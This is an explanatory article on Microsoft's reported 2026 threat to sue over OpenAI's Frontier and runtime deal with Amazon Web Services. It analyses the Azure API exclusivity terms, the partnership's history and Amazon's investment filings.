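# Microsoft's 2026 threat to sue over OpenAI's deal with Amazon Web Services

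## What was reported in March 2026, and the partnership behind it

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. Their contract gave Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to serve OpenAI's models to businesses that build them into their own software. In February 2026 OpenAI had agreed to offer a new business product, Frontier, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's competing cloud. Microsoft believed the deal could break the contract. No report of a lawsuit followed, and on 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the contract and ended the exclusivity.

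Outsiders know that contract only from the companies' summaries and press accounts. A court would have worked from the full text, so any view on who was right depends on wording the public has not seen.

### The report and the evidence for it

Reuters carried the story on the day it appeared. In the first version, Tanna described a dispute over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without violating its agreement with Microsoft, and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report. According to the newspaper, Microsoft executives thought the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter". The companies were in talks to resolve the matter without litigation before Frontier launched.

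Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as BTW Media explains, and the arrangement for Frontier was a separate transaction. Many news reports mistakenly attached the $50 billion figure to a cloud deal.

Microsoft's public statement was mild. Reuters' updated story, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), includes an emailed statement from a Microsoft spokesperson. The spokesperson quoted a sentence that Microsoft and OpenAI had published together in February, "Azure remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs," and expressed confidence that OpenAI "understands and respects the importance of living up to this legal obligation". Microsoft gave the Financial Times nearly the same line, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). Microsoft did not mention a lawsuit,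 Amazon or Frontier in the statement, and it did not accuse OpenAI of having broken the obligation. But it also did not deny that it was considering legal action, as TechSpot noted.

The threat came from an unnamed person whom the Financial Times described only as familiar with Microsoft's position. "We know our contract," the person said. "We will sue them if they breach it." The person added that if OpenAI and Amazon chose to gamble on inventive contract lawyers, "I would back us, not them." This is weaker evidence than the emailed statement. The speaker could have been an executive, a lawyer or an adviser, and the threat was conditional on a breach that had not yet happened. The speaker may also have wanted to strengthen Microsoft's position in negotiations, which were still under way, by making a public threat.

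The Information, a technology publication, also reported the dispute in March, saying that Microsoft feared a violation of its exclusivity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*. *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*, by The Information's reporters Holmes and Muppidi, later described the settlement; its title refers to the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI. It is therefore reasonable to treat the conflict as real, but much less certain how close Microsoft came to filing a complaint.

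Amazon and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. According to TechSpot's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only "stateless" access, in which the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI also maintained that it could build new products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. Microsoft answered that nobody could build a working business system on this scale without relying on stateless API calls.

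### How a model reaches a business customer

OpenAI's central asset is a series of AI models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, images or other output on request. The learning phase, called training, takes place before a model goes on sale. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. This happens every time somebody uses the model, so the demand for computing grows with the number of customers and how heavily each one uses it.

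Companies usually want a model inside their own software, and they connect to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets the software send requests to the model and receive answers. An insurer's claims system, for example, could send the text of each new claim to an OpenAI model and store the summary it returns. Under the Microsoft contract, as the news site DIGIT described it, all such API calls had to go through Azure.

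The computers that do this work are in data centres and contain expensive specialised chips. A cloud provider owns or leases data centres and charges other companies to use them. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud compete for this business, and OpenAI has used all three at different times.

Cloud companies want models to be sold on their platforms for two main reasons, the more direct being that they get paid when customers use them. Before April 2026, a customer could buy access to OpenAI's API from Microsoft or from OpenAI itself, but the model ran on Azure either way, so Microsoft earned money as either the seller or the supplier of computing. In Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, Bickley, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, applied the same logic to Frontier. Microsoft would get paid for usage if Frontier merely coordinated API calls to a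 model on Azure, but that income would presumably go to Amazon if the model ran on Amazon's computers.

The second reason is that a popular model brings in customers. A bank with all its data on AWS might still open an Azure account if Azure was the only large cloud selling OpenAI's models, and then buy storage, databases and security services there too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says the exclusive right to sell the models helped boost Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. The Financial Times, as summarized in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, also called the agreement lucrative and pointed to record Azure revenues. Neither account shows how much of Azure's growth depended on OpenAI.

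Frontier is a newer kind of product. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, describes it as a platform for building, deploying and managing teams of AI agents. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, a shop's refund agent might look up the order, check the payment record, ask a manager for approval and wait, perhaps until the next day, before sending the money.

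Such work needs a memory of what has already happened. An ordinary chatbot has less memory than it seems to, because the model must reprocess the entire conversation with each new question, as Tom's Hardware explains. OpenAI argued that this was not enough for agents in daily business use because, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, they depend on the output of several tools, require human approvals and must be able to resume after an interruption. The system that OpenAI and Amazon announced for this purpose, the Stateful Runtime Environment, was to run on AWS. Microsoft regarded this system as a way around its exclusivity.

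### From Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's

OpenAI began on Amazon's cloud. When its founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they listed AWS as a donor, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team that AWS "seems to have sneaked in there". The technology news site GeekWire published this message in January 2026 after reviewing more than 200 documents, many of them from a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims, but they include emails written at the time, which are better evidence of what Microsoft's executives wanted than later recollections would be.

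In 2016 OpenAI was receiving $50 million worth of computing from AWS for $10 million in committed funds. As that contract neared renewal, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing from Microsoft over three years. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments. In an internal presentation that August, Microsoft staff saw a chance to win over a high-profile customer and expected a "halo effect" for Azure. In November, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that Azure would become OpenAI's primary cloud. They expected to use thousands to tens of thousands of its machines in the coming months to run more experiments and train larger models.

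The relationship soon weakened. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. The Microsoft executive Jason Zander told Nadella that the cost made this a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for training and running models. But he also worried that if Microsoft let OpenAI go, it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and speak badly of Azure. This was about eight years before the Financial Times published its report.

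Microsoft's view changed in 2019, partly because of Google. In June, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. The following month, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising new technologies, and Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure.

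In a July 2019 email, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the return on Microsoft's investment, which OpenAI's new corporate structure capped. By this reasoning, the exclusive cloud rights were worth more to Microsoft than its shares, which helps explain why it defended those rights so firmly in 2026.

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, but the public learned of this only in January 2023, when Microsoft announced its third and largest investment, of $10 billion. The three investments totalled about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In May 2026, Nadella told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had contributed money, custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing, Piedmont Exedra reported. In return, he said,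 it had received a licence to OpenAI's technology and three streams of income: payments for the use of Azure, a share of profits and the return on its equity.

The exclusivity was broadest in this period. Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, would power all of OpenAI's workloads "across research, products and API services". OpenAI's research computing and customers' access to its models therefore both depended on Microsoft's cloud.

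### The renegotiations of 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI was preparing to build very large data centres with other partners under the name Stargate, and Altman had spoken several times about a shortage of computing capacity, as noted in heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. That month, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI now had to offer Microsoft any new computing business first and could go to a rival if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, primarily for research and for training models.

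Much less changed for customers. In the same announcement, Microsoft confirmed that the OpenAI API remained exclusive to Azure under a contract that ran to 2030. Although OpenAI had gained freedom over where it trained its models, it had gained almost none over where it sold API access to them. The March 2026 dispute was about this remaining restriction.

The contract changed again later in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft had bargaining power because its investment had come with approval rights over major decisions. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights covered the conversion.

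Reports differ on the date of this last renegotiation before the dispute. Reuters placed it in September 2025, when Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding deal, and wrote that this had opened the way for OpenAI's agreements with SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on 11 September, but said the two companies were still working on the contractual terms. According to GeekWire, they had given themselves 45 days to finish. The definitive agreement came on 28 October, two days after that period ended. Under it, according to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft kept its API exclusivity and gave up the right of first refusal, while OpenAI was allowed to develop some products with third parties.

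Both dates are accurate, but they refer to different documents. The October agreement is the relevant one for the legal question, because a non-binding memorandum would not normally give OpenAI new rights against Microsoft or give Microsoft grounds to sue for breach.

### Timeline, October 2025 to April 2026

- 28 October 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI announce their definitive agreement, which keeps Azure's API exclusivity and ends the right of first refusal.
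- 27 February 2026: Amazon agrees to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS becomes the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier.
- 27 February 2026: In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft (2026) maintains that Azure remains the exclusive cloud for stateless OpenAI APIs.
- 18 March 2026: The Financial Times reports that Microsoft is considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon.
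- 27 April 2026: Microsoft (2026) announces an amended agreement under which OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud.

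## What Azure exclusivity still covered after October 2025

From 28 October 2025 OpenAI could buy computing from any supplier, but the models that businesses used through its API still had to run on Azure. Journalists often used "exclusivity" loosely for several arrangements. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), for example, describes the right that Microsoft gave up in April 2026 as "exclusive rights to resell OpenAI products". But OpenAI also sold the API directly, and Microsoft's exclusive right was to host it.

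### Four separate rights

A single purchase can involve four rights. Suppose a hospital buys API access from OpenAI to summarise patients' notes. OpenAI is the seller. The model runs on Azure, so Microsoft is the host. OpenAI may also have trained the model on Azure, in which case Microsoft supplied computing to OpenAI before the hospital became a customer. Microsoft can also put the same model into Copilot, its AI assistant, because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP).

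| Right | Before 28 October 2025 | After 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing | Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity | Any supplier, with a commitment by OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| Hosting the API | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers |
| Selling API products | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft and OpenAI; third parties could help develop API products, which had to run on Azure |
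| Licensing OpenAI's IP | Microsoft exclusively, alongside OpenAI's own use | The same, with Microsoft's rights to models and products extended through 2032 |

Microsoft gave up the most on computing. The $250 billion commitment guaranteed it business, but OpenAI could still spend as much as it liked with other suppliers. According to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*, the value of contracts that customers had signed with Microsoft but not yet paid for rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the new total, or about $281 billion.

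Nadella explained this choice in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wanted customers who came to Azure for a model and then also needed databases, storage and ordinary computing. "A real workload is not just an API call to a model," he said. He did not want Microsoft to become "a hoster for one model company", renting out bare machines under a few enormous contracts. On this reasoning, Microsoft could give up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing but had good reason to keep the API on Azure.

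The right to sell OpenAI's technology had changed earlier. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator that examined whether the partnership amounted to a merger, obtained contracts and internal documents from both companies. According to its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), only Microsoft could commercialise the technology under the 2019 agreements, and OpenAI gained some rights to do so in 2021. By 2025 both could commercialise OpenAI's IP independently, subject to several restrictions. The CMA redacted the details of those restrictions, so the contract may have limited sales through rival clouds in ways neither company has disclosed.

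Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's IP was exclusive, except that OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The October agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. Its rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end by 2030. The researcher Glenn Lockwood found the announcement unclear on whether Microsoft kept both kinds of IP on different terms. The wording suggests that it did, because OpenAI placed model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running models outside research IP, and confirmed that Microsoft retained its rights to them. Microsoft could therefore keep running OpenAI's models even if Azure lost its exclusivity. The licence was also a possible obstacle for Amazon, separate from Azure's exclusivity. If OpenAI wanted Amazon itself to operate the models, it might have had to grant Amazon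 rights that it had promised to Microsoft alone.

### The search for the clause itself

The CMA came closest to describing the hosting clause. It found that the January 2023 contract required OpenAI to host all its models and services solely on Azure. But that finding describes the terms before the October 2025 changes, and the published decision has gaps at important points. One sentence about OpenAI is blank after the words "also restricted from". The CMA made these deletions at the companies' request, for commercial confidentiality.

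Microsoft's securities filings add little. US companies use Form 8-K to report important news to investors, and Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025) has the October blog post, an earnings release and an investor presentation attached as exhibits, but not the contract. Microsoft "furnished" the post rather than "filing" it, which reduces the company's legal liability for the contents. Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's report for the following quarter contains nothing on the terms of exclusivity. It covers Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI and its $13 billion of funding commitments, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of December.

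Musk's lawsuit revealed more about the partnership's history than about its cloud terms. GeekWire did not quote an exclusivity clause in its January 2026 article on the exhibits. The trial later revealed some financial terms. California Insider reported on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a target return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, with the target rising by 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. The court file is much larger than the press coverage, so the clause could still be in an exhibit that no reporter quoted.

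A prospectus for OpenAI's shares would be another place to look for the Microsoft contract. In March 2026, CNBC reported on an OpenAI document for investors that named the company's ties to Microsoft as a risk. According to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*, an OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor and denied that it related to any prospectus for a stock market listing. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had submitted a prospectus in June as part of an S-1, the registration form for a US listing. The submission was confidential, so it did not make the contract public either.

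The remaining sources are the October announcement, the joint statement of February 2026 and Nadella's remarks. All were intended for investors, customers and the press, and they don't define some terms that a lawyer would have defined in a contract.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI and Microsoft said that API products OpenAI developed with third parties would be "exclusive to Azure", while non-API products "may be served on any cloud provider". They did not define the term "API product".

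Some cases are easy to classify. A retailer whose programmers connect their own software to an OpenAI model is using an API product, while one whose staff type questions into a finished chat application is not. But many business products offer both an application and an API. A contract translation product, for example, might have a website for lawyers and an API through which the firm's document system submits files automatically. It is unclear whether the API makes the whole product an API product or only that part of it. OpenAI's later test, whether it offered a product primarily as an API, would be a sensible way to classify such products, but the word "primarily" does not appear in the October announcement.

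It is also unclear whether the freedom for non-API products applied only to those developed with third parties, which the companies had mentioned just before, or to all of OpenAI's non-API products. The broader reading is more likely. Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI* (2025) interprets the agreement as letting non-API products in general run on multiple clouds. Nadella likewise told Patel that the API, OpenAI's platform for developers, was exclusive to Azure, but that OpenAI could run ChatGPT, its finished software, anywhere.

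Two exceptions in the agreement further reduced Microsoft's control. OpenAI could provide API access to US government national security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which people can download and run on computers they choose, if the models met capability criteria that the companies did not publish.

Azure's exclusivity was to last until artificial general intelligence (AGI) was achieved, broadly meaning an AI system that matches human abilities across most kinds of intellectual work. The contract has its own definition, which the companies did not include in the announcement. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, so a declaration by itself could not end the exclusivity.

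The exclusivity also had a calendar limit, which the companies left out of the post. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft (2025) told investors that API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". This matches the CMA's finding that the 2023 contract ran to 2030. The IP rights run later, to 2032, and Lockwood gives that date for both. Nadella said on the same call that he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI, as the contract defined it, "anytime soon". Microsoft therefore had reason to expect about five more years of exclusivity when OpenAI began looking for ways to sell agents through Amazon.

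### "Stateless" in the February 2026 joint statement

On 27 February 2026, the day of the Amazon announcements, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement on their websites. They said that nothing announced that day changed the terms they had described in October, and that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements". They also said that the revenue share, the percentage of revenue that one partner pays the other, had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, and that OpenAI remained free to commit to additional computing elsewhere.

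But in February the companies described Azure as the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" APIs, a word they had not used in the October post. The October wording gave Azure exclusive rights to API products developed with third parties, whether or not those products had a memory. Read literally, the February wording does not cover stateful APIs, which store a task's history so that the customer's software does not have to resend it each time.

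OpenAI could plausibly argue that the word "stateless" marked the true limit of the contract, and that lawyers reviewing a statement on such a sensitive subject would not have let it through without a reason. Microsoft could plausibly answer that the companies had expressly left the October terms unchanged, so the word only described how OpenAI's API normally worked. OpenAI's argument becomes much stronger if the contract uses the word, while Microsoft's becomes much stronger if the contract refers only to API products.

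Nadella had already used the word "stateless" in one interview by November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in another. Nadella replied that an OpenAI partner that wanted a stateless API would have to get it from Azure. Dylan Patel, the other interviewer, then suggested that OpenAI and a partner might build something stateful together. "No, for even that they'll have to come to Azure," Nadella said.

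Nadella's answer is useful evidence of how Microsoft's chief executive understood the deal before any dispute with Amazon was public. He used the word "stateless" but did not accept that making a product stateful would exempt it from Azure exclusivity. His answer is hard to reconcile with the October terms, which let OpenAI serve a non-API product from any cloud even if it had built the product with a partner. He may have meant only that the model calls inside such a product had to go to Azure. He was also answering quickly in conversation, and a court would give more weight to the contract's wording.

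In the February statement, the companies promised that any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration with a third party, "including Amazon", would be hosted on Azure. In October they had sorted whole products into two groups, but this promise applied to individual calls, so a single product could be divided between two clouds. For example, an agent sold through AWS to check employees' travel expenses might keep its memory, permissions and record of approvals on Amazon's computers. But whenever it sent a self-contained request to an OpenAI model, for instance to check whether a receipt matched a claim, the model would have to run on Azure.

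The February wording was narrower than October's because it did not mention stateful APIs, but wider because it applied to stateless calls even inside a product that was not an API product.

The companies separately promised that OpenAI's first-party products, which it sells under its own name, "including Frontier", would "continue to be hosted on Azure". This promise applies regardless of whether a product is stateful or customers reach it through an API. The companies did not write that Azure would be the only host, although they had used the word "exclusive" for stateless APIs a few lines earlier. OpenAI could arguably keep the promise by running Frontier on Azure while running further copies on another cloud, though Microsoft would probably have regarded that as a trick. The companies singled out Frontier on the same day that AWS became its exclusive third-party distributor, most likely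 to assure Microsoft that the product would stay on Azure even when Amazon sold it.

### Four hard cases

OpenAI would very likely have been within its rights to run ChatGPT for consumers on servers rented from AWS. The October terms would allow this if ChatGPT is a non-API product, and Nadella's remarks to Patel leave little doubt that Microsoft saw it that way. The February promise on first-party products complicates this, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's best-known product. But if that promise meant hosting on Azure alone, it would have taken away a freedom OpenAI already had, in a statement that was supposed to change nothing. ChatGPT's own software also has to send requests to a model, but if such internal requests counted as API calls, OpenAI could hardly run any product outside Azure, and the October freedom for non-API products would be nearly worthless.

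The companies probably did not intend Azure's exclusivity to stop AWS from downloading an open-weight OpenAI model and offering it on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from several developers. The February statement gave Azure exclusivity over stateless APIs "that provide access to OpenAI’s models and IP", so on the most literal reading AWS could not offer the model through a stateless API. But once OpenAI has published a model's weights under a licence that lets others use them commercially, AWS can run the model without any service from OpenAI, and the API belongs to Amazon. The October permission to release open-weight models also included no condition about clouds. The main uncertainty is whether the particular model met the unpublished capability criteria.

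The October terms are clearest about defence agencies. OpenAI could serve the Pentagon's API requests from AWS because the terms let it supply US national security customers "regardless of the cloud provider". The February statement omits this exception, but the companies confirmed that the October terms still applied. The exception would not obviously extend to the US tax authority, which is part of the government but not a national security body, or to an allied country's defence ministry. A private contractor building software for the Pentagon might or might not count as a national security customer. Nadella referred more loosely to exceptions for "the US government and so on", which could suggest a wider category, but the published wording is the safer guide.

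Suppose OpenAI and a software company build an agent to handle customers' orders and want to run it on AWS. Under the October terms, they could use any cloud if customers log in to a finished application, but they would have to use Azure if customers' programmers use an API to build the agent into their own systems. Under the February statement, Azure would have to host any stateless calls to OpenAI's models in either case, but Microsoft and OpenAI did not specify where the agent's memory and other components could run.

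Nadella took the strictest position on this kind of product. Dylan Patel asked him about a case in which Salesforce, a business software company, trained a model with OpenAI and then deployed it on Amazon's cloud without using an API. Nadella replied that, apart from a few exceptions such as the US government, they would "have to come to Azure". The published terms would allow some jointly built agents on AWS, at least in part, but Microsoft's chief executive appeared to rule them out almost entirely. The Stateful Runtime Environment, which OpenAI was building with Amazon, fell into this disputed area.

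## What Amazon bought, and the difference between hosting and distribution

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" with Amazon that included an investment and four commercial arrangements. Only some of these five parts could conflict with Azure's exclusivity.

| Piece | What the companies agreed | Could it touch Azure's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Amazon invests $15 billion, then $35 billion | No |
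| Stateful Runtime Environment | OpenAI and AWS build it together and offer it on Amazon Bedrock | Yes, if it counts as an API product or makes stateless API calls |
| Frontier | AWS becomes the exclusive third-party cloud distributor | Yes, if AWS also runs it |
| Computing capacity | OpenAI adds $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion AWS contract | Not the purchase, but possibly what OpenAI runs on it |
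| Custom models | OpenAI and Amazon develop models for Amazon's customer-facing products | Possibly, depending on how Amazon reaches the models and who runs them |

### Money in both directions

Amazon's $50 billion was for shares in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, it was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, with SoftBank and Nvidia each putting in $30 billion. On those figures, Amazon would own about 6% of OpenAI once it had paid in full. Buying shares doesn't involve running or selling models, so the investment could not by itself violate Azure's exclusivity.

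The payments for computing go the other way, from OpenAI to Amazon. OpenAI agreed to expand its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion, to $138 billion. Network World reported an expansion "to" $100 billion, which is $38 billion too low. OpenAI was promising Amazon twice as much in new spending as Amazon was promising to invest. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) noted that some readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News worried about such circular financing. The circularity doesn't affect Azure's rights, but it is a good reason not to add the investment and the spending together.

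As part of the larger contract, OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's cheaper alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. The industry uses electrical power as a rough measure of computing capacity, and a large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt. The commitment covers the Trainium3 chip and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expected to begin delivering in 2027.

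OpenAI was entitled to buy this capacity, as Microsoft confirmed on the day of the Amazon announcement. Using the Trainium chips to train a new model would not affect Azure's exclusivity, but using them to answer an ordinary API customer's requests would.

### When Amazon had to pay the $35 billion

OpenAI told the public that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", but the terms allowed almost three years. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), submitted to the US securities regulator, summarises those terms. The signed letter attached to it, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is the best public evidence on the money because it is the contract itself.

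The first $15 billion was due on 31 March 2026 under a separate agreement. For the remaining $35 billion, an Amazon subsidiary could buy the shares whenever it liked, in whole or in part, and Amazon guaranteed its obligations. Two events would oblige it to buy everything that was left:

- OpenAI meets certain milestones. Amazon then has five business days from receiving notice.
- OpenAI lists its shares in the United States. Amazon must pay four weeks after OpenAI gives notice of the plan, or five business days after OpenAI publishes its registration form, whichever is later.

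The commitment expired on 31 December 2028 at the latest. If neither event had happened by then, Amazon could keep any money it had not yet invested.

Amazon blacked out the milestones. GeekWire reported that The Verge and others had speculated that the milestones were tied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), as parts of Microsoft's contract were. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the speculation was wrong. But his statement doesn't rule out a payment that falls due when AGI is reached, which is what the speculation was about.

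Several other redactions could matter more to a dispute with Microsoft. Both paragraphs of a condition headed "Commercial Agreements" are redacted. Amazon also removed the definition of "Material Breach", a term that does not seem to appear in the readable clauses. The redacted condition may therefore have let Amazon withhold the money if OpenAI seriously breached one of its business contracts with Amazon.

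The definition of a "Specified Event" is missing too. Such an event could delay the payment, or end the commitment if it occurred before a stock market listing and remained unresolved a year after it. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of its senior managers learning of one. These terms would fit a lawsuit or a regulator's order, but also many other events.

The readable text directly links the investment to the business arrangements. Amazon's obligation to pay for the shares and OpenAI's obligation to sell them would end "automatically and immediately" if the joint collaboration agreement were validly terminated. Amazon would keep any shares it had already bought. AWS and an OpenAI subsidiary signed the collaboration agreement on the same day as the letter. Amazon describes it in the 8-K as the contract under which it would make "certain services using OpenAI models" available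 to itself and on AWS. The likely reason for tying the two together is that Amazon was investing partly to get those services for its cloud customers, and did not want to owe OpenAI up to $35 billion after losing them.

Neither a complaint from Microsoft nor a breach would have ended the commitment by itself. AWS or OpenAI would have needed a right to terminate the collaboration agreement, and would have had to use it. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a court order keeping one service off AWS would have created such a right. Bickley, the analyst quoted by Network World, said the $50 billion investment depended on the delivery of Frontier. The filings don't support this for the first $15 billion. Their unredacted terms link the rest to the collaboration agreement as a whole, though a redacted condition could concern Frontier. Even so, the link gave both companies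 a strong financial reason to continue the collaboration.

### The runtime and the custom models

The Stateful Runtime Environment was the part of the deal that came closest to conflicting with Azure's rights. OpenAI and AWS were building it together so that developers could use it, with OpenAI's models, through Bedrock. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the system would run "natively" in Bedrock, inside the customer's AWS environment. OpenAI and Amazon expected to launch it within a few months.

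Because Amazon was a third party, OpenAI's deal complied with the October 2025 terms only if the runtime was not an API product or the exclusivity covered only stateless APIs. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) warned of this problem on the day of the announcement, saying the two companies would "have to tread carefully".

The announcement left open whether the models inside the runtime would run on Amazon's computers. Altman and Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, were clearer about the product, by then called Bedrock Managed Agents, in an interview with the business newsletter Stratechery on 24 April 2026. Garman said that some of it would run on Trainium and some on GPUs, and that customers' data would stay inside the Bedrock environment. Altman agreed with the interviewer that Azure offered direct access to the API while Amazon offered a managed service,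 and said he felt "very good" about that division "as a way to start".

Altman and Garman were therefore planning to run OpenAI's models on AWS, and they said so in an interview three days before Microsoft publicly gave up its exclusivity. Altman probably knew by then that a new agreement was close, so the interview is weaker evidence of what the two companies believed in February that the old contract allowed.

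The custom models drew less attention. Amazon's developers could tailor OpenAI's models for Amazon's customer products, alongside Amazon's own Nova models. OpenAI did not name any products, but Axios mentioned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Axios also wrote that Amazon could offer custom versions of the models "directly", which sounds broader than the announcement. Someone who talks to Alexa is using a finished Amazon product, while a company that pays AWS for access to a customised OpenAI model is buying something much closer to an API.

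Even Alexa's use of OpenAI's models could have conflicted with the February promise on stateless calls, or with Microsoft's exclusive licence if Amazon ran the model itself. Open-weight models would have avoided most of these conflicts. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, The Information reported that AWS customers would get customised versions of open-weight models.

### What Frontier does, and whether it had launched

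When OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier on 5 February 2026, it compared deploying agents in a large organisation to hiring employees, who need to learn how the business works, get access to the right systems and know what they are not allowed to do.

The platform connects to a company's databases, customer records and internal applications, so every agent can use the same information. It gives agents an environment where they can open files, run code and use other tools, and they build up memories of past work. Managers can evaluate the results. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, which matters to companies such as banks that must be able to show who had access to an account.

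OpenAI's main example was a company whose engineers spent nearly half their time working out why hardware tests had failed. Agents collected the logs, documents and code for each failure and identified the most likely cause. OpenAI reported that this cut the work from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. The figure comes from launch publicity, and OpenAI did not name the company.

Customers can use Frontier to manage OpenAI's agents, agents they have built themselves and agents they have bought from other suppliers. Those agents can run on local machines, in the customer's cloud or on systems that OpenAI hosts. Even without the Amazon deal, a company with its data on AWS could therefore have used Frontier to manage agents running there, while the OpenAI models those agents called ran on Azure.

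Reports from March 2026 differ on whether Frontier was already on the market. InfoQ gave 5 February as its launch date. On 18 March, Business Today called it "upcoming" and reported that the companies were still negotiating before its launch. Network World described a "limited preview" with a small group of AI companies, including the legal software developer Harvey.

OpenAI's own post resolves most of this. Frontier became available to "a limited set of customers" on 5 February, and OpenAI planned to open it to more over the following months. HP, Oracle and Uber were among the first to adopt it. Network World appears to have confused customers with partners, because OpenAI listed Harvey and the others as software developers that would build on Frontier. The launch the negotiators had in mind was probably the wider release or the start of sales through AWS.

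OpenAI and Amazon had described AWS's role only in the future tense. If AWS was not yet supplying Frontier on 18 March, it could not yet have broken Azure's exclusivity by running it. This fits the conditional wording of the threat in the Financial Times.

### Selling a product and running it

Hosting means running a product on a provider's computers. Distribution means selling or supplying the product to customers, no matter whose computers it runs on. If a manufacturer bought Frontier through its AWS account but the software ran in a Microsoft data centre, AWS would be the distributor and Azure the host.

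If Amazon were only the distributor, it might earn a commission on the sale, while Microsoft would be paid for the computing and receive its share of OpenAI's revenue. If AWS also did the hosting, Microsoft would receive only the revenue share.

OpenAI made AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier. OpenAI could still sell Frontier directly, but no other cloud company could sell it. On a plain reading, this excluded Microsoft too, so its sales staff could not have offered Frontier to customers even though it ran on Azure.

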